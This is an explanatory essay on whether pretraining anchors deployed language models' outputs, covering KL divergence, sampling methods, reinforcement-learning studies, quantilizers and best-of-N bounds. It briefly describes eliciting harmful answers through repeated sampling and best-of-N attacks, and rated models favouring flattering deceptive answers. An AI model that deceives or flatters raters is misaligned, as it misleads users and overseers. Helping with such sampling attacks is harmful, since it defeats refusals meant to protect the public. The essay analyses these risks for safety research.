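# Whether a pretrained model's prior still protects when the model answers billions of queries

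## Background: language models as distributions, and how much they are used

A language model is a computer program that reads a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. Their answers are random draws from those probabilities, so two people who ask the same question may well get different answers. Nearly all of the probability normally goes to unremarkable answers, but a little goes to false or dangerous ones. AI safety researchers disagree about how much this small probability matters once hundreds of millions of people use the same model.

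### How a model produces an answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. The text that the model has to continue is its context. The model uses the context to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to one. Software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

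The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For an answer of three tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ in a context c:

P(x₁x₂x₃ | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c, x₁) · P(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂)

The probability of each token depends on the tokens already drawn, so one unusual draw near the start can change everything after it. For example, if a model that nearly always refuses some request happens to draw "Sure" instead of "Sorry" as its first token, the most likely continuation is to help with the request.

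Whoever runs the model can change the token probabilities before the draw, usually by setting the temperature, T. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 makes them roughly 99%, 1% and 0.01%, and 2 makes them roughly 70%, 22% and 7%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token, and the answer to a repeated query hardly varies. Many services also discard the least likely tokens before the draw, setting their probability to exactly zero. Softmax alone never gives a token zero probability, so plain sampling at a temperature of 1 can produce any possible string, though most strings are so unlikely that nobody will ever see them.

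A single answer can be a poor guide to the distribution of answers a model could give. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests from a public test set, including a request for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the same model answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1.0, with the wording unchanged, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. An automated judge scored the answers, and all five models are small by the standards of 2026, so the figures illustrate the mechanism better than they describe today's leading products.

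Chance affects both which queries people send to a public model and which answer the software draws for each one. Angell and colleagues treat these as separate things to test, and say that most safety tests vary the query but sample only one or a few answers to each. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a sampled answer to it shows the behavior in question. The per-query probability, p, is the average of the elicitation probability over all the queries the deployed model receives. A model can have a tiny p even if the elicitation probability is close to one for a handful of queries.

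### From raw text to a product

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers start with a neural network whose weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are random. They run it over a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code, and at each position the network assigns probabilities to the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nothing in the procedure rewards truth or kindness. The resulting model continues text the way such text usually continues, so the opening lines of a recipe lead to the rest of a recipe, and the opening lines of a threatening letter probably lead to more threats.

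A model trained only to predict text assigns probabilities to possible outputs in a given context. These probabilities are its prior, also known as the pretrained distribution. They depend on the context, so there is no single probability that the model will produce a threat. Threats are rare after a question about train times and common after half a page of menacing text.

A pretrained model may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore put it through post-training to make it a better assistant, mostly using two methods. In instruction tuning, they train the model on requests paired with good answers, which it learns to imitate as it earlier imitated web text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a human rater or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement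 learning is less tied to existing text, since an answer can score well even if nobody has written anything like it. To limit how far the model drifts, many developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from a reference model. The reference is often the instruction-tuned model rather than the pretrained one, so a model can be close to the reference and still far from the pretrained prior.

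Two more things affect the answers the public gets from a trained model. One is the system prompt, text that the company behind a product places before the user's message. It may set a role or a tone, or list what the model should refuse. Because the system prompt is part of the context, it shifts the probabilities of every answer that follows without changing the weights. In the experiments for *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, for example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used system prompts to give a model an occupational setting such as sales or medicine. They then asked it whether it would prefer to create new policies or analyze existing ones, and counted the first choice as a mild sign of power-seeking.

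An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its outputs. If a user asks it to fix some software, the model's first output might be a command to open a file. The program runs the command, adds the file's contents to the context and calls the model again. The next output might be an edit or a command that runs a test. A trajectory is the whole sequence of outputs and observations in one run. One request can set off hundreds of calls to the model, and the user never reads most of the outputs.

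### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Anyone who wants to say that post-training has left a model near its prior needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The standard one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which the mathematicians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. Write P for the prior and Q for the deployed model, both in the same context. Then

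D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. In words: draw an output from the deployed model, work out how many times likelier it is there than under the prior, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over many draws. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and can never be negative. It has no upper limit.

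A case with two outcomes shows how it behaves. Suppose that in some context the prior gives an ordinary answer a probability of 0.99 and an odd answer 0.01, and that after post-training the figures are 0.90 and 0.10. The divergence is

0.90 · ln(0.90 / 0.99) + 0.10 · ln(0.10 / 0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats.

The odd answer is now ten times as likely, and the divergence is about a seventh of a nat. Whether that is a small change depends on what the odd answer is, which the formula does not include.

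Order matters too. With the roles of P and Q exchanged, the same numbers give

0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.90) + 0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.10) = 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.071 nats,

so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, where the way there is as long as the way back. The first version, D(Q‖P), averages over what the deployed model really puts out, and it is the version that developers normally use for the penalty in reinforcement learning (with the reference model in the place of P).

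The divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to an output that is impossible under P. Plain softmax sampling avoids this because it gives every token a nonzero probability, but the divergence can become infinite when a service discards unlikely tokens. The divergence between two distributions over whole answers is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so it can be sizeable for a long answer even if the probabilities at each token have barely changed.

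### How many answers

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), a post about its annual developer conference. The post's wording, "our collective 1.2B weekly users", leaves some doubt about which products the number covers. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, used the number for ChatGPT on stage. The weekly figure was 900 million in late February, according to CTV News.

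The newest public count of messages is from July 2025, when ChatGPT processed more than 2.5 billion queries a day. That date comes from Click Vision's statistics page. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, which its publisher keeps updating, still gives 2.5 billion as the latest daily figure OpenAI has disclosed. Both are secondary sources. According to Voronoi's summary, an OpenAI study found a similar figure of about 2.6 billion consumer messages a day by mid-2025.

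Today's number is very probably higher. Weekly users have grown by a third since February, and individual users also seem to write more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, in a 0.1% sample of recent accounts, users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. The sample excludes people who sent nothing for 28 days after opening an account, so the 50% describes those who took to ChatGPT rather than everyone who tried it. The study gives no new total. The 2.5 billion, from the summer of 2025, is best read as a minimum, and it covers only one company's chatbot.

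Other firms' software also sends traffic to models through APIs, which are interfaces for programs, and providers report this traffic in tokens. On October 28, 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company's own model APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times the rate a year before (statement reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%*, 2026). The rate was about 22 billion one quarter earlier and 16 billion the quarter before that, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Gemini app, Google's counterpart to ChatGPT, has passed one billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year before. OpenAI said earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had some 900 million weekly users, that its own APIs were processing more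 than 15 billion tokens a minute.

Token counts do not convert directly into numbers of answers. "Processing" presumably covers the text that models read as well as the text they write, and an agent may read a long document to write a one-line reply. The token figures are therefore better evidence of growth than of the number of separate draws.

Public figures on agent use count users, not the runs they start each week or the model calls in each run. ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for delegating office tasks and programming, together had more than 35 million weekly users at the end of September, according to company figures in 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. Codex alone had just over 2 million when OpenAI published its API figure. The second product accounts for part of the difference, but agent use is clearly growing,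 and at the September conference OpenAI also introduced agents "that can take on ongoing responsibilities". Ordinary chat is also shifting toward delegated tasks. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which draws on messages from individual accounts, people at work were more than twice as likely as people outside work to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something.

According to Anthropic, a safety evaluation before release might cover thousands of examples of a model's behavior, while the model in public use might process billions of queries every day. A jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, could fail every time in several thousand trials and still work once in a million attempts.

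Defenders of pretraining argue that a model trained on ordinary human text is very unlikely to produce anything extreme in reply to any one query. Even if they are right, an output that almost no individual user will ever see may still appear somewhere every day, because so many users receive so many replies. How much does a low risk in one reply reassure us about all the replies together?

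## The claim that pretraining keeps outputs near typical behavior

According to the anchoring claim, a deployed model's outputs stay near typical behavior because software draws them from the prior, or from a distribution that training has held close to the prior. The claim answers a particular worry. An optimizer that is free to choose any high-scoring output might choose something no person would ever write or do, simply because nobody thought to score it badly. Defenders reply that a language model does not search that whole space. Their argument has three steps:

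1. The prior puts nearly all of its probability on ordinary, human-like text, because nearly everything people write is ordinary.
2. Post-training moves the model only a limited way from the prior.
3. Sampling from the model, or searching among its samples for the best one, therefore turns up ordinary outputs almost every time, and extreme outputs stay about as unlikely as they were under the prior.

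Different people defend different steps, and someone can accept the second without drawing any conclusion about safety.

### The Bayesian version

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give one of the clearest statements of the safety case in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, before arguing against it. They consider training a model with a KL penalty that becomes large if the model often does something that a purely predictive model almost never does. If very bad outcomes are unlikely to begin with, they write, this method "ensures they remain very unlikely".

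The mathematics behind this is usually put in Bayesian terms. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from what goes wrong without a penalty. A model that maximizes reward alone ends up putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. With a penalty of weight β, training instead aims at the distribution

Q*(x) = P(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

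where P is the distribution before reinforcement learning, r(x) is the reward for output x, and Z rescales everything to add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule. P is the prior belief, the exponential is the evidence, and Q* is the updated belief.

In its strongest form, the anchoring claim is that the less likely an output was under the prior, the more reward it takes to make it common. If β is 0.1 and one odd answer scores 0.5 higher than all the others, its odds go up by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. An answer with a prior probability of 1% would then appear 60% of the time, but one with a prior probability of one in a billion would appear only about once in seven million responses. The rarer answer would need a reward advantage of about 2.1 to become as likely as all the others combined.

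*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts the same reading, with the pretrained model as the prior, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for an agent's whole trajectory. But the formula describes the target of training, which real training may not reach. Korbak and colleagues also point out that the reward is a learned, exploitable proxy for what people want. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors in the reward are extreme enough, a model can collect enormous reward with almost no KL divergence, although the reward models tested in the paper did not seem to have such errors.

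### Typical, rare and impossible

"Unlikely" can mean three things. Typicality means ordinary outputs together have a probability close to one. Rarity means some category of bad outputs, B, has a probability below some small number. Impossibility means B has a probability of zero. The table applies each meaning to 2.5 billion queries a day, the ChatGPT figure from July 2025.

| Notion | Statement | Example | Average number a day |
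|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | P(ordinary) ≥ 1 − ε | ε = 0.001 | up to 2.5 million outputs that are not ordinary |
| Rarity | P(B) ≤ δ | δ = 10⁻⁹ | up to 2.5 outputs in B |
| Impossibility | P(B) = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Typicality is a weak guarantee because, even if 99.9% of outputs are typical, the other 0.1% could be garbled spelling or incitement to murder.

Rarity only makes sense for a category of outputs, not for an individual text. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of one half, that exact answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, whether it is a pancake recipe or a bomb threat. The low probability of a particular harmful text is therefore not reassuring, because every text of that length is extremely improbable.

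Given enough queries, any output with positive probability has an expected count above one. Only a probability of zero rules an output out regardless of the number of queries, and the anchoring argument doesn't establish that. Plain softmax sampling gives every string some probability. In the Bayesian formula, the exponential is positive for every finite reward, however low, so this kind of training can make an output rarer but can't remove it.

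Some methods reduce the probability of an unwanted output to exactly zero. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Multiplying the prior by a function that equals 0 for texts with a curse word and 1 for all others, then rescaling, rules out cursing. In practice, software can check each answer against a word list and draw again if it finds a match. This works at any volume as long as the check never errs, which is realistic for a list of words. No such list exists for lies, and a filter that misses one lie in a thousand is useful because it makes lies a thousand times rarer, but their probability stays above zero.

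### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Discarding unlikely tokens before sampling also sets their probabilities to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the fewest most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the first two, whose probabilities become roughly 91% and 9%. The third can no longer occur at that position.

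Top-p sampling blocks some bad outputs. Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry" 99.99% of the time and with "Sure" 0.01% of the time. Top-p sampling at 0.95 removes "Sure" completely, no matter how many people send that request.

But a text can be unusual even if none of its tokens is. Suppose the software chooses ten times during an answer between a continuation with a probability of 90% and another with 10%. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps both options each time. The answer that takes the less likely option all ten times has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. If each of 2.5 billion daily queries could lead to such an answer, someone would receive one about once every four days. Top-p sampling can even make a surviving text slightly more likely than before, because it redistributes the probability of discarded tokens among those it keeps.

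In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to math problems with top-p at 0.95 and a temperature of 0.6, both of which make unlikely tokens rarer. They checked by hand the 25 school-level problems that a base model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time, and found at least one correct answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The truncation had left these uncommon chains of reasoning intact, and it would treat an uncommon chain of malicious reasoning the same way.

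### Ordinary text includes lies and threats

Even if the prior anchors a model perfectly, it only holds the model to what people write, some of which is deceitful or cruel. Korbak and colleagues note that language models reproduce the offensiveness, bias, harmfulness and dishonesty of their training data, though they give no rates. Call the probability of a given bad output under the prior its base rate, b. If post-training changes nothing, the per-query probability p equals b. Suppose, purely for illustration, that b is one in a million for deliberately deceptive answers. At 2.5 billion queries a day, the model would then give about 2,500 such answers daily.

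Dividing the Bayesian formula for one output by the formula for another shows when training changes such a rate:

Q*(x) / Q*(y) = P(x) / P(y) · exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / β )

If raters can't tell a deceptive answer from an honest one, both get the same reward, and training leaves the odds between them where the prior put them. If raters prefer the deceptive answer, perhaps because it flatters them, training raises its odds. Training therefore reduces deception only where raters notice it and give it a lower reward.

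Defenders can accept all this. Human malice is familiar and mostly small in scale, and societies have courts, editors and spam filters to deal with it. The anchoring claim was meant to address conduct that no human would contemplate, and a model that misbehaves only as often and as badly as people do is much less frightening than an unconstrained optimizer. I think this reply is fair for a single answer but less comforting if one model gives billions of them.

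Cohen and colleagues dispute the claim that pretraining keeps outputs near typical behavior. They argue that in situations unlike its training data, a predictor of human conduct cannot rule out actions that its human demonstrators would never take. If it represents its uncertainty accurately, it must give those actions some probability, and reinforcement learning can then amplify them. They prove a version of this for an idealized Bayesian predictor, and in their analysis more training data helps only extremely slowly. They acknowledge that the theory might not carry over to neural networks, so they also fine-tuned a language model with a penalty for diverging from Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

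### How far post-training moves a model

The second step of the argument is empirical. Most of the recent evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics or coding problems and rewards the correct ones.

It is no longer safe to assume that a language model was trained with an explicit KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models had one, but DAPO, a popular recipe for RLVR, leaves it out. Yue and colleagues also removed it from their comparison of training methods. When they put a small penalty back, the model did about as well on its first attempt but much worse over 128 attempts, so the penalty did not preserve the variety of the base model's answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* had already noted that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping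 training early.

Reinforcement learning seems to stay fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained some copies with reinforcement learning and others with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning produced much smaller KL shifts and did less damage to older skills. They attribute this to the fact that reinforcement learning only adjusts answers the model already samples, while supervised fine-tuning can pull it toward any answers.

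The study supports the second step only in part, because its starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Given the study's results, that tuning may have moved the model further from the prior than the later training did.

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the token probabilities of the base Qwen2.5-32B with those of versions trained with RLVR, at each position in the trained models' answers to competition problems. The probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and at more than 98% under SimpleRL, a more constrained method. Where they clearly differed, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Even under DAPO, the base model gave only about 5% of these tokens a probability below 1%.

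Small changes to tokens can still add up to a large change in the answer. Meng and colleagues had the base model write answers, replacing its tokens with the SimpleRL model's where the two disagreed. About 38 replacements per answer, less than 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%. If the base model gave each of those tokens a probability of one third, it would pick all of them about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

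The paper's measure is also barely sensitive to rare outputs, which matter most here. The paper used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that stays finite when truncation creates zeros, and counted a position as clearly different when the divergence exceeded 0.1. A token whose probability rose from practically zero to one in 10,000 would add only about 0.00003, even though that is an enormous change for a service that answers billions of queries.

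### Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the prior

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models anything new or just helps them more reliably find solutions they could already find. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. When k is large, pass@k measures rare outputs.

Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR adds nothing new to a model. Their RLVR-trained models beat the base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29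 within 64 samples. The likely reason, given in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), is that training has no success to reinforce if no sampled answer is correct.

These results give the anchoring claim some support, since they suggest that training works with material the prior already contains. But they also show that sampling a model hundreds of times turns up much that a few samples would miss, and that training readily makes a rare output common when that output is rewarded.

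Sharpening a model means raising the probability of every whole answer to some power and rescaling. With a power of 4, an answer that was 1,000 times less likely than another becomes a trillion times less likely, so rare outputs almost vanish. If reinforcement learning did only this, it would support the claim that pretraining keeps outputs near typical behavior. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether sharpening accounts for the gains on 120 competition problems, where reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sharpening the base model brought no consistent gain. Training had instead changed particular decisions, some of them at the start of the answer. Using the trained model's token at about 4% of positions recovered 90.5% of the improvement, and forcing the base model to start with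 "Alright" recovered 35%.

Other studies find that training can teach a model to solve problems its base model could not. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles from an old computer game, so that no solution in that language could have appeared in pretraining. Their starting model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary reinforcement learning failed. They then gave partial credit for a while before rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

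Zero successes in 12,800 attempts is compatible with an average success rate of up to about one in 4,000, so the experiment can't settle whether training created the ability or strengthened one the model already had but very rarely showed. The difference hardly matters for the anchoring claim, because either way a behavior too rare to show up in testing became the normal one.

Several results suggest that training can do more than sharpen a model, or make its already likely answers more likely. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solved three competition problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained one could solve, with answers that were very improbable under the base model. The method in *Rebellious Student* (2026) was over ten times as likely as rival methods to turn tokens with a base probability below 0.1% into the model's first choice.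 In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning that started directly from a pretraining checkpoint improved results at both one and 32 attempts. The paper proposes that sharpening appears when earlier fine-tuning has already shown the model solutions to the same problems.

The gains are not always large. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that a trained agent solved 81% of one group of tool-use questions within 64 attempts, compared with 77% for the base agent, and that training brought no gain in pure mathematics. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) may reconcile the two camps. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning went beyond the base model only if pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were at the limit of what the model could do.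 If that holds more widely, pretraining does least to keep outputs near typical behavior on tasks it covered only lightly.

All of these studies reward and count correct solutions, so they show what happens to rare behavior that the reward favors, which is the case a defender should worry about. They indicate little about rare harmful behavior that the reward neither favors nor punishes.

### Models with much more reinforcement learning

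Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. In the largest of these tests, *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters. They report that each side of the dispute is right about a different stage of training. An initial "discovery" phase widened the range of problems the model could solve, and a longer "sharpening" phase then made it more reliable within that range.

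Step-by-step reasoning was very improbable under the pretrained model, so in the first stage they deliberately amplified improbable tokens, using a KL penalty as an anchor to keep training stable. They then fine-tuned the original model on shortened versions of the best answers and dropped the penalty for the next stage, because they thought it would restrict exploration unnecessarily.

Outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on the leading commercial models. They would need probabilities from both the pretrained model and the finished product, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally release their pretrained models. The public therefore doesn't know how far the most widely used systems have moved from their priors.

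## What an anchor guarantees for a single query

What an anchor guarantees for a single answer depends on how it limits the deployed model's movement from its prior, so even a perfect measurement of how far the model had moved would not settle it. A ratio bound guarantees that no output is more than a fixed number of times likelier than under the prior. A KL budget limits the KL divergence between the deployed model and the prior. The two have similar consequences for common outputs but very different ones for rare outputs. If the prior gives a bad output one chance in a trillion, a KL budget of 1 nat, with no other restriction, would allow its probability to rise to about 4.3%. Picking the best of six samples fits within the same budget but keeps the probability at or below six in a trillion.

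For one fixed query there is nothing to average over, so the per-query probability p is the same as the elicitation probability.

### Ratio bounds and quantilizers

With P for the prior and Q for the deployed model, a ratio bound of R means that Q(x) ≤ R · P(x) for every output x. Adding this up over all the outputs in a bad category B gives

p ≤ R · b

where b is the base rate. If b is 10⁻¹² and R is 10, p is at most 10⁻¹¹. Nobody has to know in advance what the bad outputs are, because the bound covers every category at once. An output that is impossible under the prior stays impossible.

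Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a decision rule around such a bound in 2015. She wanted an alternative to software that always takes the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced her work, gives the example of a system that aims only to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Her quantilizer ranks the possible outputs by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the prior's probability. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their prior probabilities. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer draws at random from the top 10% of what the prior would produce.

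The ratio bound takes two lines to prove:

- If x is in the top fraction, Q(x) = P(x) / q, because the outputs in that fraction have a total prior probability of q and must now add up to one.
- If x is outside it, Q(x) = 0. Either way, Q(x) ≤ P(x) / q.

(An output that straddles the cutoff gets only part of its share, so the bound holds for it too.)

A statement about harm follows directly. Let c(x) be the cost of output x, which may be zero but never negative. Then

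Σ Q(x) · c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(x) · c(x)

so the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of sampling from the prior, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designer doesn't need to know the cost function. This is the main attraction of the theorem, since an optimizer is most dangerous where its designer has forgotten to count some cost.

Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher average score while guaranteeing that expected cost never exceeds 1/q times the prior's, whatever the costs turn out to be. All the cost might fall on a single output, so the guarantee requires that no output be more than 1/q times as likely as under the prior. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within that cap because it raises the best output's probability to the cap, then the next best's, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

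The bound is weak if q is very small or the prior makes harmful outputs likely. A quantilizer with q set to one in a billion is close to a maximizer, and it could raise an output's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when they make many decisions in a row.

### When a ratio bound limits harm

The inequality for probabilities always holds, but the one for harm assumes that the designer has overlooked only harms and no benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without this assumption. Carey divides the true value of an action into an explicit score, which is available to the system, and a hidden part that the designer left out. The prior consists of human demonstrations, whose hidden part is at least −k on average. If the hidden part can never be positive,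 a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average explicit score minus k/q. For example, if the average hidden loss in the demonstrations is 2 points and q is 0.1, the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most 20 points.

This guarantee disappears if the hidden part can be hugely positive as well as hugely negative. If half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half a hidden harm of 1,000, the demonstrations have no hidden loss on average. But if the harmful half scores slightly higher, a 0.5-quantilizer takes a harmful action every time. Carey shows that in this setting only pure imitation has any guarantee. If the hidden part has a known limit on how bad it can get but none on how good, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or outright maximization, and quantilization in between does worse.

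It is debatable which setting describes a chatbot. The assumption that no large hidden benefit cancels the harm seems reasonable for an answer that leaks a password or helps someone build a weapon, but less reasonable for advice that changes the course of someone's life.

Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an agent that maximized the points leaned forward and fell over. In all three tasks, quantilizers that imitated only the best-scoring human demonstrations beat the agents that maximized the score. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including the only task where the theorem applied. However, the theorem describes an exact quantilizer, and Carey's were neural networks that approximated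 one using 380 to 3,835 recorded attempts.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A service can get a ratio bound without knowing any of the prior's probabilities. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to a query, a program scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The user can only receive an output in B if at least one of the N samples was in B, and the chance of that is

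1 − (1 − b)ᴺ ≤ N · b

The same argument applies to each individual output, so best-of-N sampling makes no output more than N times as likely as it is under the model that generated the samples. This ratio bound holds even if the scoring program ranks the worst possible answer first.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution. If F(x) is the probability that a random answer scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower, then

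Q(x) = F(x)ᴺ − F⁻(x)ᴺ

When N is 6 and the scoring program ranks an output with a base rate of 10⁻¹² first, the probability of returning that output is about 6 × 10⁻¹². If the program ranks it last, all six samples have to be that output, and the probability falls to 10⁻⁷². The program can therefore suppress a rare output far more than it can promote it.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the original model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.96 nats for N = 6. Earlier papers had treated this formula as the exact value, but it can be far higher than the true divergence. If the model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

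Attackers can use the same method by asking a model for thousands of answers and keeping the most harmful one. Because they choose N, the number of answers, they also choose the ratio bound.

### What a KL budget allows

Suppose that a model stays within a KL budget of K nats for a given query. To find out how likely the bad category B could be, divide all possible outputs into those in B and everything else. Grouping outputs together never increases a KL divergence, so

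p · ln(p / b) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − b)) ≤ K

Separating the logarithms turns the left-hand side into

p · ln(1/b) + (1 − p) · ln(1/(1 − b)) − H(p)

where H(p) = −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes. The entropy is at most ln 2, and the middle term is never negative. Dropping the middle term and putting ln 2 in place of the entropy gives p · ln(1/b) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

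p ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/b)

For b = 10⁻¹², ln(1/b) is about 27.6, so a budget of 1 nat limits p to 1.69/27.6, or 6.1%. The simplifications make this bound slightly loose, and solving the original inequality numerically gives the exact ceiling of about 4.3%. Best-of-6 sampling, which also has a divergence of less than 1 nat, permits at most 6 × 10⁻¹², a ceiling lower by a factor of seven billion.

The gap arises because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. If an output becomes 43 billion times more likely, the logarithm of its ratio is only 24.5, and the average weights that value by how often the deployed model produces the output. Kwa and colleagues use the same two-outcome calculation to find the divergence from mixing one chosen output into a model's answers, which is very small when the output is mixed in with small probability. The table gives the smallest divergence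 that could raise an output with a base rate of 10⁻¹² to a given probability.

| Probability under the deployed model | Times likelier than under the prior | Divergence needed (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 0.000000006 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 0.000013 |
| 0.1% | 1 billion | 0.020 |
| 4.3% | 43 billion | 1.0 |
| 50% | 500 billion | 13.1 |

A KL budget alone would keep the probability of this output below one in a billion only if it held the model within six billionths of a nat of the prior. That would leave almost no room for training.

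Making the output rarer under the prior barely helps either. If its prior probability b falls from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁴, the ceiling for a budget of 1 nat only falls from 4.3% to 2.0%, whereas under a ratio bound it would fall by a factor of a trillion.

The 4.3% is the most the budget allows, not a forecast. To reach it, training would have to use the entire budget to make this one output more likely and leave the relative probabilities of all the others unchanged. Ordinary training uses its divergence on tone, format, accuracy and whatever else earns reward. In the Bayesian formula for KL-penalized training, with a penalty weight of 0.1, the bad output would have to earn about 2.5 more reward than everything else to reach 4.3%. Training would also have to sample the output, and reinforcement learning on sampled answers will almost never produce a particular output that turns up once in a trillion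 samples, unless changes to more common outputs happen to make it more likely.

A defender of the anchoring claim can reasonably say that the worst case needs something to push the model toward it, but can't cite the small divergence as evidence that nothing has. A divergence of 1 nat could mean that the model has become more polite or that it does something terrible in 4% of its answers.

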